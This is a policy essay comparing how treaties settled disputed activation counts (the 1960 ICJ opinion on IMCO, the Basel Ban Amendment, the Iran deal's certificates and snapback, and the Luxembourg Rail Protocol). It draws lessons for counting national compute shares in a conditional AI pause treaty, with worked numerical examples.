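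## Two disputed counts: ship-owning nations in 1960 and the Basel waste amendment

When the IMO checked Indonesia's fleet in 2015, it had trouble measuring the ships, but nobody doubted that a ship flying the Indonesian flag counted for Indonesia. Governments had fought over that rule in 1959 because it affected committee seats, and the International Court of Justice settled it in 1960. A later dispute concerned a ban on exporting hazardous waste, which three-fourths of the parties to a treaty had to ratify. Governments took more than seven years to agree on whether that meant the parties at the time they adopted the ban or the current parties. In both disputes, they argued mainly about what the treaty required them to count, and very little about the figures.

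### Eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations

The IMO began as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), whose founding convention took effect in March 1958. Its Maritime Safety Committee had 14 seats. Under Article 28(a), the Assembly of all member states was to elect the committee from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety", and at least eight of those elected had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The convention did not define a ship-owning nation.

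When the Assembly first met, in January 1959, the Secretary-General gave it a list of members ranked by registered tonnage, taken from the 1958 tables of Lloyd's Register. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. Both were flags of convenience, where foreign owners registered ships, often to save money. Nobody challenged the figures, but Britain proposed that the Assembly vote on each country in the order listed until eight had won a majority.

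Liberia lost by 14 votes to 11, with three abstentions. Panama lost by 14 to nine, with five abstentions. Two of those five came from Liberia and Panama, which by then considered the election void. The last two of the eight seats went to France and West Germany, which ranked ninth and tenth.

The United States and Liberia argued that there was nothing to vote on, because the nations with the eight largest fleets in Lloyd's Register were automatically entitled to seats. The American delegate added that Liberia and Panama together had 15% of the world's active tonnage, too much for a safety committee to leave out.

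Britain replied that ships "had really to belong to the countries in question", and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to safety at sea. The Dutch delegate agreed that a country's registered tonnage might not reflect its real importance in shipping at all. But the British delegate rejected any inquiry into shareholders' names and nationalities as unnecessarily complicated. That left the Assembly to judge for itself which countries were the largest ship-owners. Norway later proposed taking the tonnage under a state's flag, subtracting the part that foreigners own, and adding what the state's nationals own under other flags.

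A simple ownership test might not have changed the result. According to a Liberian motion summarised in the file that IMCO sent to the International Court of Justice, Liberia would have ranked fifth and Panama still eighth if ships counted only when registered in the name of a country's nationals. This is probably because many of the ships formally belonged to companies incorporated in the two countries, whoever owned those companies. To exclude both countries by measurement, the Assembly would probably have had to trace the companies' shareholders.

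Liberia then proposed asking the Court for an advisory opinion. The delegates could not agree on a question about tonnage, so they asked only whether the committee's membership complied with the convention. Liberia, Panama and Britain co-sponsored that wording, and the Assembly adopted it with one abstention and no votes against.

### The Court chooses registered tonnage

On 8 June 1960, the International Court of Justice answered, by nine votes to five, that the committee did not comply. Its opinion, *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), first considers whether the Assembly had any choice, then how to measure a fleet.

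Several governments had argued that the word "elected" implies a free choice. The Court held that the word takes its meaning from its context, and that "shall be the largest ship-owning nations" is an instruction. It also noted that every draft since 1946 had used "selected" until someone changed it to "elected" between 1 and 5 March 1948. Apparently nobody discussed the change, so it was probably not meant to give the Assembly an important new power.

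The Court thought only two measures deserved serious consideration, the tonnage a state's nationals owned and the tonnage registered under its flag. It chose registered tonnage, partly because IMCO already used it elsewhere. In 1958 the United Nations had used Lloyd's Register to check whether the tonnage condition for the convention's entry into force was met, and no one had asked who owned the ships. IMCO's dues also depended mainly on registered tonnage. The Assembly had adopted that scale four days after the election, so Liberia was to pay dues based on a large fleet even though the Assembly's majority had not considered it a large ship-owning nation.

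The Court added that shipping treaties since 1910 had commonly treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it. Shareholdings would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure", while registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". The Court also considered the committee's purpose. IMCO could only recommend safety rules, so it needed the cooperation of the states with legal authority over the ships.

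The 1958 count was routine, but two years later it was evidence in a case over the disputed measure. Similarly, if governments negotiating an AI pause first use a measure of computing power for a minor purpose, such as setting dues, they will find it hard to argue later that the same words mean something else in the activation clause.

Two of the five judges in the minority wrote opinions, and the main one was by the Court's president, Helge Klaestad. In *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad* (1960), he argued that a country must meet two conditions under Article 28(a). The Assembly first decides which nations have an important interest in maritime safety, which is a matter of judgement, and the eight seats then go to the largest ship-owners among them. He relied on the French text, in which a full stop separates the two conditions and the second begins with "eight at least of these countries".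 On this reading, the Assembly could lawfully leave out Liberia and Panama however one measured their fleets, so Klaestad took no view on tonnage or ownership.

The Court argued that the guarantee of eight seats would mean nothing if the Assembly could exclude any country it considered uninterested in safety. Klaestad replied that the article had no reason to require an interest in safety if a large fleet automatically proved it. The drafting history favours the Court, since the negotiators plainly wanted the biggest fleets to control the committee. But Klaestad was right that the article combines a measurement with a judgement. An AI pause would invite the same argument if it counted the computing power of "states with a significant role in frontier AI", because a majority could remove a country from the count by declaring its role insignificant.

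The other dissent did deal with ownership. Moreno Quintana (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, distinguished registering ships from owning a merchant fleet. He thought a fleet should reflect a country's real economy, through a genuine link between the owner and the flag. A 1958 convention on the high seas, not yet in force, had adopted that idea. He also objected that the tables came from a private organisation and that nothing in the IMCO convention gave them a deciding role. The majority considered the genuine link irrelevant once it had chosen registered tonnage.

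### What IMCO did next

An advisory opinion does not bind the organisation that asks for it, but IMCO complied. The Assembly normally met only every two years, so ten months passed before it could act. Its resolution of 6 April 1961, IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961), dissolved the committee and set up a new one that followed the Court's interpretation. It also confirmed everything the old committee had done since 1959, so that no safety measure lapsed because of the committee's improper membership. Liberia received a seat on the new committee. Panama, which had ranked eighth, did not, presumably because other fleets had overtaken it by then, as can happen under a live count.

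The members later changed the rule. IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965), which took effect in November 1968, enlarged the committee to 16 seats and reserved eight of them for members chosen "from among the ten largest shipowning States". The Assembly could leave out any two of the ten. Its choice of eight countries in 1959 would have been lawful under the new rule, since France and West Germany were ninth and tenth on the list. The amendment kept the Court's measure but restored much of the discretion the Court had denied the Assembly.

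The wider dispute over flags of convenience also continued. The Court had decided only how to count ships for one article of one treaty, so governments that disliked the answer could keep arguing elsewhere. Sturmey's *The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* describes how the shipping committee of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, took up the economic effects of the genuine link in 1974.

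Computing power could be counted in at least three ways, by where a chip stands, whose companies own it or whose developers use it, and these may point to three different states. Counting by location is closest to registered tonnage. Inspectors can visit a data centre, and the host government has the authority to shut it down. Norway's formula would give a count by ownership. If a country hosts 3 million H100-equivalents, foreigners own 1 million of those, and its own companies have 500,000 abroad, its weight is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 million. Counting by user is closest to the activity that a pause would stop, but customers can change from week to week, and the certifier would need the data centre's private records. Location is probably the best basis, as long as the pause also forbids members' companies to train models on chips in other countries.

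### Three-fourths of which parties?

The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989, controls international trade in hazardous waste. On 22 September 1995 its parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which prohibits members of the OECD and the European Union, and Liechtenstein, from exporting such waste to countries outside that group. Under Article 17(5), reprinted in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Basel Convention*, an amendment enters into force ninety days after ratification by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them".

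Read literally, this condition is circular, because treaties normally use "accept" as another word for "ratify". If 20 parties ratify an amendment, those 20 are also the parties who accepted it, so only 15 ratifications are needed and the condition is met. Even a single ratification would meet it. The phrase had to mean something else, and governments found two possibilities. Under the "fixed time approach", the threshold was three-fourths of the parties that belonged to the convention when the conference adopted the amendment. Under the "current time approach", it was three-fourths of the parties at the time of the count.

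The two readings require very different numbers:

| Reading | Parties | Three-fourths | Ratifications needed | Ratifications received by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, September 1995 | 87 | 65.25 | 66 | 0 |
| Current, March 2004 | 159 | 119.25 | 120 | 44 |
| Current, October 2011 | 178 | 133.5 | 134 | 71 |
| Current, September 2019 | 187 | 140.25 | 141 | 97 |

Under the current reading, the number of ratifications required rose by three for every four countries that joined the convention, whether or not they supported the amendment. From March 2004 to September 2019, 53 more parties ratified it, but the requirement rose by 21, so the shortfall shrank only from 76 to 44. A live count of computing power would have the same problem on a larger scale.

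The convention's secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs for advice, since the UN Secretary-General is the depositary. The office replied on 8 March 2004 in a memorandum, extracts of which the secretariat has published. When a treaty is silent or ambiguous, the Secretary-General counts the parties that exist when each ratification arrives. He uses the fixed approach only if the treaty specifies it, and the office thought this one did not. Two months later the office confirmed its advice, but acknowledged that no precedent applied and that the negotiating records did not appear to help.

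This practice matters for an AI pause because it makes a live count the default. It applies to numbers of parties, not shares of computing power, but a depositary might well apply the same reasoning to a clause that required 75% of the world's computing power without giving a date for measuring it. Negotiators who want a frozen baseline should therefore say so in the text.

Campaigners for the ban thought the legal office was wrong. *Intervention BAN Amendment*, a statement to the parties' meeting in 2008, asked why the drafters would have added "who accepted them" if they had simply meant three-fourths of the parties. The objection is fair because the current reading gives those words no purpose. But the fixed reading also has a weakness, because it treats every party in 1995 as having accepted the amendment, even those that did not intend to ratify it.

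### The decision of 2011

In February 2007 the legal office explained that its own view was only a fallback. The depositary would follow an interpretation that the parties formally agreed on, but one adopted by majority vote would only be "taken into account, together with the context". Supporters of the ban therefore had good reason to seek an agreement that nobody opposed rather than simply outvote the others.

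The parties had begun consultations in 2006 and took the matter up again in 2008 without settling it. Indonesia and Switzerland then started informal talks, which led to a proposal for the meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, in October 2011. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 October 2011* (2011) records that the European Union, Colombia, Egypt and Iraq supported the fixed approach, while Japan and India asked for more discussion. One participant asked how this approach could be reconciled with the UN's legal advice and was told that the conference had the authority to choose.

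On the last day of the meeting, the parties adopted the fixed approach. Japan, Australia and New Zealand said they preferred the other approach but did not block the decision. None of the three had ratified the ban, and the fixed approach would bring it into force sooner.

The wording made it easier for them to give way. The decision, reprinted in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, applies "without prejudice to any other multilateral environmental agreement", so it set no precedent for other treaties. It also says that the interpretation does not compel any party to ratify. The decision was one of seven parts of a package that also dealt with illegal trade and safe waste management. Japan pledged $200,000 for work on the waste management guidelines.

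The parties had chosen a rule but had not written down the resulting number. Before the decision, some had calculated the requirement under the fixed approach as 62, which implies 82 parties in 1995. The Indian research group Centre for Science and Environment, in *178 countries agree to ban exports of toxic wastes to developing countries*, reported it as 68 out of 90. The official figure became 66 out of 87. The three totals may differ because some countries had ratified the convention by September 1995 but were not yet formally parties. Attaching a list of the parties to the decision would have prevented the confusion.

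Ratifications from countries that had joined the convention after 1995 did not count. In 2013, only 51 of the 75 ratifications counted towards the required 66, according to the campaign group Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*. The Centre for Science and Environment had expected the remaining ratifications to take two or three years from the decision, but they took almost eight. Ratifications by St Kitts and Nevis on 29 August 2019 and Croatia on 6 September brought the count to 66, and the amendment entered into force on 5 December. If the requirement had been 68, Croatia's ratification might not have been enough.

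The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent waste dumping* (2019) puts the convention's membership at 187 by then. The 97 parties that had ratified made up only 52% of that membership, although the treaty required three-fourths. The ban could have started with just the 66, or 35%. Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Russia, India and Brazil were among the countries that had not ratified, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019). Under the current approach the amendment would probably still not be in force, since InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, lists only 104 parties to it.

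### Settling a count by court or by conference

The Court gave its opinion less than 15 months after receiving the question, and IMCO had a new committee about 27 months after the disputed election. But the Basel parties took more than seven and a half years from the legal office's first advice to their decision, because their conference met only every two or three years and they wanted an agreement that everyone could accept. Even six months, the time the Court took to give its opinion on the Genocide Convention, would be slow for an AI pause.

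Both methods ended the dispute over the count, though both answers were open to legal objection. IMCO's members followed the opinion and then amended the article by the ordinary procedure. In the Basel case, the Secretary-General applied the parties' interpretation in 2019, and there seems to have been no challenge. An advantage of a conference is that the governments bound by the interpretation have agreed to it. But a conference can also choose a reading for the result it produces, and the Basel interpretation cut the number of ratifications needed from 134 to 66 after 71 had already arrived. A similar change to a pause agreement could require governments to stop training much earlier than they had expected when they ratified.

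The losing side accepted the outcome in both cases, although in 1959 it had been the majority in the Assembly. Britain had helped to write the question for the Court, which made the answer harder to reject. It also gave up very little, since the committee could only make recommendations. Japan gave up even less in 2011. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that the ban applies only to parties that have consented to it. In a dispute over an AI pause, the losing side could include a government that had already ratified and would have to halt its largest training runs.

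Waiting also did less harm in these cases. IMCO could confirm two years of the old committee's work in a single sentence. Countries that supported the ban on waste exports could apply it at home without waiting for the amendment to take effect, and by the Basel Action Network's count, 35 of the 41 countries covered by the ban had ratified it or put it into national law. Members of a conditional pause would be unlikely to start pausing before the condition was met.

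Both methods also relied on existing institutions. IMCO's convention allowed it to refer legal questions to the Court, and the Basel Convention had been in force since 1992, so its parties had a conference that could interpret it. A new pause treaty would have no such conference until it took effect. A ruling on the meaning of "computing power" also would not settle how many chips a country has. The judges in 1960 could rely on tonnage figures that both sides accepted, but no such figures exist for chips.

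## The Iran nuclear deal and the Luxembourg Rail Protocol: activation by certificate

Courts and conferences can settle what a treaty's words mean, but they are not well suited to counting equipment. In two agreements, governments named an existing organisation in advance to certify that a condition had been met. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, sanctions relief began when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites, reported that Iran had taken certain steps. The Luxembourg Rail Protocol took effect when a railway organisation certified that a registry was working. No government appears to have contested either certificate. But the Iran deal also had a procedure for restoring sanctions that required no certificate, and governments have disputed it twice.

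### From Adoption Day to Implementation Day

Iran concluded the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political arrangement that no state ratified as a treaty. The legal changes at the UN came from the Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* of 20 July.

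The deal took effect on Adoption Day, 90 days after the Council endorsed it. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the date as 18 October 2015. The date depended only on the calendar, so nobody had to verify anything first.

The participants then had to prepare for the main exchange, on Implementation Day. *Annex V*, the deal's timetable, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required the EU to adopt a regulation ending its economic sanctions and the American president to issue waivers, both to take effect only on Implementation Day. In the meantime, Iran had to do the physical work on its reactor and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

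Implementation Day would come when the IAEA had verified the steps listed in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 of the annex. The European and American measures would start at the same moment. Seven earlier UN resolutions would end as soon as the Security Council received the agency's report. The Council did not have to vote on the report, so no permanent member could veto the result.

Governments could prepare for an AI pause in the same way, by passing laws that halt training on the day a certificate arrives. Iran took a larger risk than its partners because it had to dismantle equipment before receiving any sanctions relief, but no member of a conditional pause would have to stop training early.

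### Forty findings

The agency issued its report on 16 January 2016. IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) is five pages long and confirms forty separate points under the eleven paragraphs of the annex, including these:

| Subject | What the agency confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| Arak reactor | Iran had removed the reactor vessel and filled its openings with concrete |
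| Heavy water | a stock of no more than 130 tonnes |
| Natanz enrichment plant | no more than 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type |
| Level of enrichment | no more than 3.67% at any declared facility |
| Fordow enrichment plant | no enrichment, and no nuclear material on the site |
| Stock of enriched uranium | no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 3.67% |

Many of these are upper limits, which are easier to confirm than exact quantities. Some cover only the facilities that Iran had declared, so the agency did not have to prove that no secret plant existed. A few were harder to verify. For example, the agency confirmed that Iran was not building centrifuge types that the deal did not list, although a small workshop could build them in secret.

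In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini called the agency's report "essentially an item-by-item checklist" and complained that it gave few details and left several questions unanswered. That is a weakness for anyone who wants to check the agency's work. But a longer report would have given governments more to argue about, and the Council's resolution required only confirmation that Iran had taken the steps.

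The agency could answer quickly because its inspectors were already in Iran. They had been monitoring an earlier interim deal until the day of the report, as another IAEA (2016) document records. Iran also wanted a positive finding, so it had a strong reason to show inspectors what they needed to see.

The annex did not require slow work to be finished before the certificate was issued. Iran had a further year to finish some of the changes at Fordow, so those changes could not delay Implementation Day.

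The governments, not the agency, judged whether the limits were strict enough, whether Iran was trustworthy and whether the other governments had really lifted their sanctions. If Iran thought it was not getting the promised relief, it could complain to the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants, but no independent inspector checked American and European compliance. In an AI pause, every member would promise to stop and rely on the others to stop, so a certifier would have to examine them all.

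The deal also gave the agency the much broader task of determining whether all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. If the agency concluded that it did, further sanctions would be lifted earlier. Because that conclusion might take many years or never come, the deal set a fallback date eight years after Adoption Day. That date arrived in October 2023, before the agency had reached that conclusion. A fallback date would be harder to accept in a conditional pause, because it could oblige states to stop training without any assurance that their rivals had joined.

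### Bringing sanctions back without a certificate

The procedure for restoring UN sanctions was called snapback. A participant that thought Iran was breaking the deal could complain to the Joint Commission. The complaint could then go to foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both, and the whole process would take 35 days unless the participants extended it. A government that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".

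The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution didn't pass, the old sanctions would return automatically. A permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution, but could not use its veto to protect Iran from them. Just Security, an American website on law and policy, describes the process as impossible to block.

A state could complain if it believed Iran had broken the deal, and no one had to certify the breach. The resolution allowed only a participant in the deal (a "JCPOA participant State") to complain, but it named nobody to decide whether a government still qualified.

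### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend a ban on arms sales to Iran that was due to expire in October. Only two of the 15 members voted in favour, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

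Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. His notification, which the American ambassador forwarded in *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), lists six breaches and cites a June IAEA report for each. The breaches include enriching uranium above 3.67% and holding more than 300 kg of it, limits the agency had checked in 2016.

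France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, largely agreed with the United States about the facts. They complained of "systematic Iranian non-compliance" in the same statement in which they rejected the American notification. They argued that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal, so it could no longer use the procedure.

The United States replied that the list of participants was fixed. The legal paper in Craft (2020), *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, pointed out that paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the "JCPOA participants" by name and includes the United States. It called the term "fixed in content and fixed over time". The paper argued that the Council could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part. The Council had evidently thought about who should have the right, because it added the word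 "State" in paragraph 11, which excluded the European Union. The paper also argued that the deal was not legally binding, so leaving it had not broken any obligation whose breach could end the United States' rights under the resolution.

A group of international lawyers answered that the list did not make any state a participant. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Legal Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020), a state became a participant by voluntarily joining the deal, and the resolution only attached certain rights to that status. On this view, the United States lost those rights when it left. Iran also objected that a state violating its own commitments could not claim rights from them, and that the United States had not gone through the deal's dispute procedure.

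The text does not settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* notes that the deal has no withdrawal clause, that the Council had never changed the American status, and that the resolution does not address a government that stops carrying out its commitments. But it also notes that the United States neither called itself a participant nor acted as one. The American reading fits the list of names well, but it would let a government that had left the deal destroy it for those that remained, which the Council probably did not intend. A sentence stating whether a departing state kept its rights would have prevented the dispute.

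The Basel parties had also argued over whether to use a fixed or a current list, but they could take years to agree, whereas the Council had 30 days in 2020.

If no member submitted a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one. The presidency rotates monthly, and Indonesia held it in August. On 25 August its ambassador said he could take no further action because members disagreed. Thirteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, had written to oppose the American move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Niger took over in September and took the same position, as The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reported.

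Both presidents therefore represented governments that had already taken sides. Niger had co-signed one of the letters of opposition, which is reprinted in the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representatives* (2020). The presidents may well have been right about the law, but neither was a neutral judge of whether the notification counted.

Nobody put forward a draft, so the Council never voted. The sanctions would return automatically after 30 days without a resolution, but only if the notification was valid, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was. On 19 September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* quotes a letter in which the three European governments called the American announcement "incapable of having legal effect".

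On the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the Council that there seemed to be uncertainty about whether the process had begun, and that it was not his place to proceed as if there were none. In the letter, available in Spanish as the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 19 de septiembre de 2020 dirigida a la Presidencia* (2020), he offered to help restart a sanctions committee and a panel of experts if the Council clarified the matter, but the Council never did.

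His caution was consistent with the limited role of a depositary, but it left the UN sanctions without a committee, a panel or an official list of targets, so they stayed lifted in practice. According to ASIL Insights (2020), other governments broadly ignored the American claim. The Biden administration dropped it in February 2021.

### The European notification of 2025

The three European governments, which had never left the deal, used the procedure on 28 August 2025. They had little time left, because the resolution and its snapback clause were due to expire on 18 October. This time the Council's president proposed a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, but the Council did not adopt it. A proposal by China and Russia to delay until April 2026 also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions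 Reimposition* (2026).

China, Iran and Russia rejected the result. In a joint letter of 18 October, they argued that the three governments had "ceased to perform" their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. They added that the resolution had expired and that this ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had made the first two arguments against the United States in 2020.

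The case for the European notification rests on the resolution's wording. Paragraph 11 requires a notification from a participant state that believes there has been significant non-performance, and does not require that state to have met its own commitments. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure first. The three governments had also referred Iran to that procedure in January 2020, as the American notification that year mentions. The US government's *The United States Welcomes the Initiation of Snapback* (2025) adds that they could have acted at any time since 2019 but had tried diplomacy first.

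The objection about the dispute procedure has some support in the deal, which expects a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. But describing those efforts is much less demanding than proving that every stage was completed. The three governments had a stronger case than the United States did in 2020, when Russia's own ambassador said that a participant in the deal could trigger snapback.

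Their success was incomplete because the revived sanctions needed a committee to run them and experts to monitor them, both of which required further Council decisions. Massoud (2026) reported in August 2026 that members had still not agreed on who would lead the Council's committees that year (*Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

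On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had not begun work in the year since the sanctions returned, because the Council never approved the experts Guterres had proposed (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). The Russian delegation said the Council no longer had any basis even to discuss the matter, because the resolution had expired in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

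The sanctions remain in effect for the UN and for the governments that accept them. France has said it will study how to enforce them without the panel. One option is a monitoring team of like-minded countries, like the one some governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept its findings.

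### The rail registry

Under the Luxembourg Rail Protocol, an international convention on financing expensive equipment also covers trains. A bank that finances a locomotive can record its claim in an international registry, and the claim then generally takes priority over unregistered and later claims. If the protocol had entered into force before the registry existed, lenders would have had nowhere to record or look up claims and could not have used their new rights.

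Diplomats adopted the Luxembourg Rail Protocol in February 2007. Under Article XXIII, it could enter into force only after four states had ratified it and the depositary had received a certificate confirming that the registry was "fully operational". It would take effect on the day the certificate arrived or three to four months after the fourth ratification, whichever was later.

The secretariat of the registry's supervisory authority issues the certificate. The protocol makes an existing body in Bern, the Intergovernmental Organisation for International Carriage by Rail (OTIF), the secretariat. OTIF could therefore act before the protocol was in force, unlike the new bodies in the AI pause drafts, which would receive chip registers only after the pause had begun.

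Spain became the fourth state to ratify the protocol in January 2023, after Luxembourg, Gabon and Sweden. The European Union had also joined but did not count as an additional state. Four ratifications alone would have brought the protocol into force that spring, but it also needed a certificate from OTIF. The certificate arrived on 8 March 2024, and the protocol entered into force the same day.

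The registry was therefore ready 17 years after the protocol's adoption and about 14 months after the fourth ratification. The 17 years are probably a poor guide to how long the technical work took, because Regulis, the private company that runs the registry, earns its income from users' fees and had little reason to finish a system that nobody could yet use.

The certificate had no deadline, so OTIF could in principle have delayed the treaty indefinitely. This mattered little because OTIF wanted the registry to succeed and no ratifying state stood to lose from its opening. Governments and companies that wanted more time would put pressure on a certifier for an AI pause, so the agreement would need to state when the certifier must report and what happens if it doesn't.

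### Why these certificates held

The IAEA and OTIF each answered a narrow question about something they could examine. The disputes of 2020 and 2025 were about who could file a complaint, whether the complainants had followed the right procedure and whether the resolution was still in force. Better inspections would not have settled these disputes, since in 2020 the Americans and Europeans relied on the same agency's findings. Similarly, even a perfect count of chips would not prevent a dispute over whether a state that had announced its withdrawal from an AI pause still counted as a member.

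The agency needed access to the evidence for its 2016 report, and it could not produce the same report today. Its inspectors left Iran after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, and the agency has since been unable to verify a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Iran opened its sites in 2015 because it wanted sanctions relief. A government that wanted a pause to start would have a similar reason to let inspectors see its chips, but governments outside the agreement would not.

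Naming the certificate's issuer in advance made the most difference. The Council had promised to end the old resolutions when it received the IAEA's report, so any government that disliked the finding would have had to challenge a procedure it had already accepted. Nobody had similar authority to decide whether a snapback notification was valid. That question was left to the Council's presidents, whose governments were parties to the dispute in 2020, and to the Secretary-General, who declined to answer it.

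A government that accepts a procedure in advance may still reject the result. Russia and China had voted for Resolution 2231, including the clause under which no veto could stop snapback. They could not prevent the sanctions from returning in 2025, but they could still block the experts who were supposed to monitor those sanctions. A conditional pause would have the same weakness if its inspectors needed fresh approval after the certificate was issued, because a government that had disputed the count and lost could still prevent anyone from checking whether training had stopped.

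## A worked example: fixing compute shares at signing

The inspectors who certified Iran's compliance in 2016 compared what they saw with limits written into the deal. A pause that fixed its weights at signing would likewise need to list each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Published estimates are good enough to show that the United States would have a veto at any sensible threshold, but they don't settle China's weight, which varies by a factor of three depending on the method.

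### National shares in late 2026

The most recent estimates are from the research group Epoch AI, which announced them on 27 October 2026 and derived them mainly from customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), this method works because manufacturers send almost all advanced AI chips through Taiwan for packaging, when a factory joins a chip to its memory.

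A state has a veto when its weight exceeds 100 minus the threshold, which gives these results:

| | Share of compute since 2022 | Veto at any threshold above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 28% |
| China | about 10% | 90% |
| All other countries, acting together | about 18% | 82% |

With a threshold of 75%, the United States and a few allies holding another 3% could start the pause while China continued training. To give China a veto, the threshold would have to be above 90%. But the United States and China together hold only 82%, so they would also need several other countries, and any group of them holding 10% could block the pause. If negotiators want the pause to require both powers, it is simpler to name them in the activation condition and use the compute threshold only to bring in other countries.

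Freezing the weights would make little difference to the American veto. At a threshold of 75%, the American share would have to fall to 25% for the veto to disappear. Even if American compute stopped growing, compute in the rest of the world would have to grow to almost eight times its current size.

China's position is less certain. Epoch AI gives no error range for the national shares, but its estimate of chip smuggling suggests how wide it would be. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the median, 1.6 million at the low estimate and 2.9 million at the high one. If the 10% share corresponds to the median, China's true share could be between 8% and 15%.

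Other methods widen the range further:

| Basis of the estimate | China's share | Veto at any threshold above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips traced to owners | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Compute added since 2022 | about 10% | 90% |
| Performance of known computing clusters, May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Number of chips | about 18% | 82% |

The lowest figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which reports that 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have been attributed to China. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners, and some of those may be in China too. The cluster figure is an older estimate by Epoch AI, which put the United States at about three-quarters on the same basis. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure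 is opaque. The 18% comes from 何, who attributes the gap between China's share of chips and its share of compute to its reliance on weaker chips.

China would not have a veto at a 75% threshold on any of these estimates. A 90% threshold would be an especially bad choice, because China's veto would depend on whether "about 10%" meant 9.9% or 10.1%.

### The frozen and live counts

Let w be a state's share of world compute at signing, in per cent. If n states have ratified, the frozen count is the sum of their shares:

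frozen count = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The live count uses their compute on the day of the count, c, and the world total on that day, C:

live count = 100 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ C.

Suppose the world has four countries and the threshold is 75%. A, B and C double their compute every 12 months, and D does so every six months. These rates are invented, and they lie on either side of the real one. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

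| Country | Compute at signing | Growth in 18 months | Compute after 18 months | Share after 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | × 2.83 | 169.7 | 50.7% |
| B | 20 | × 2.83 | 56.6 | 16.9% |
| C | 10 | × 2.83 | 28.3 | 8.5% |
| D | 10 | × 8 | 80.0 | 23.9% |
| Total | 100 | | 334.6 | 100% |

A and B ratify after 18 months. The frozen count is 60 + 20 = 80%, so the pause starts. The live count is

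100 × (169.7 + 56.6) ÷ 334.6 = 67.6%,

so on current figures it would not start. Almost a third of the world's compute is outside the agreement, although the treaty's own arithmetic puts the figure at a fifth. The live count for A and B had already dropped below 75% about nine months after signing.

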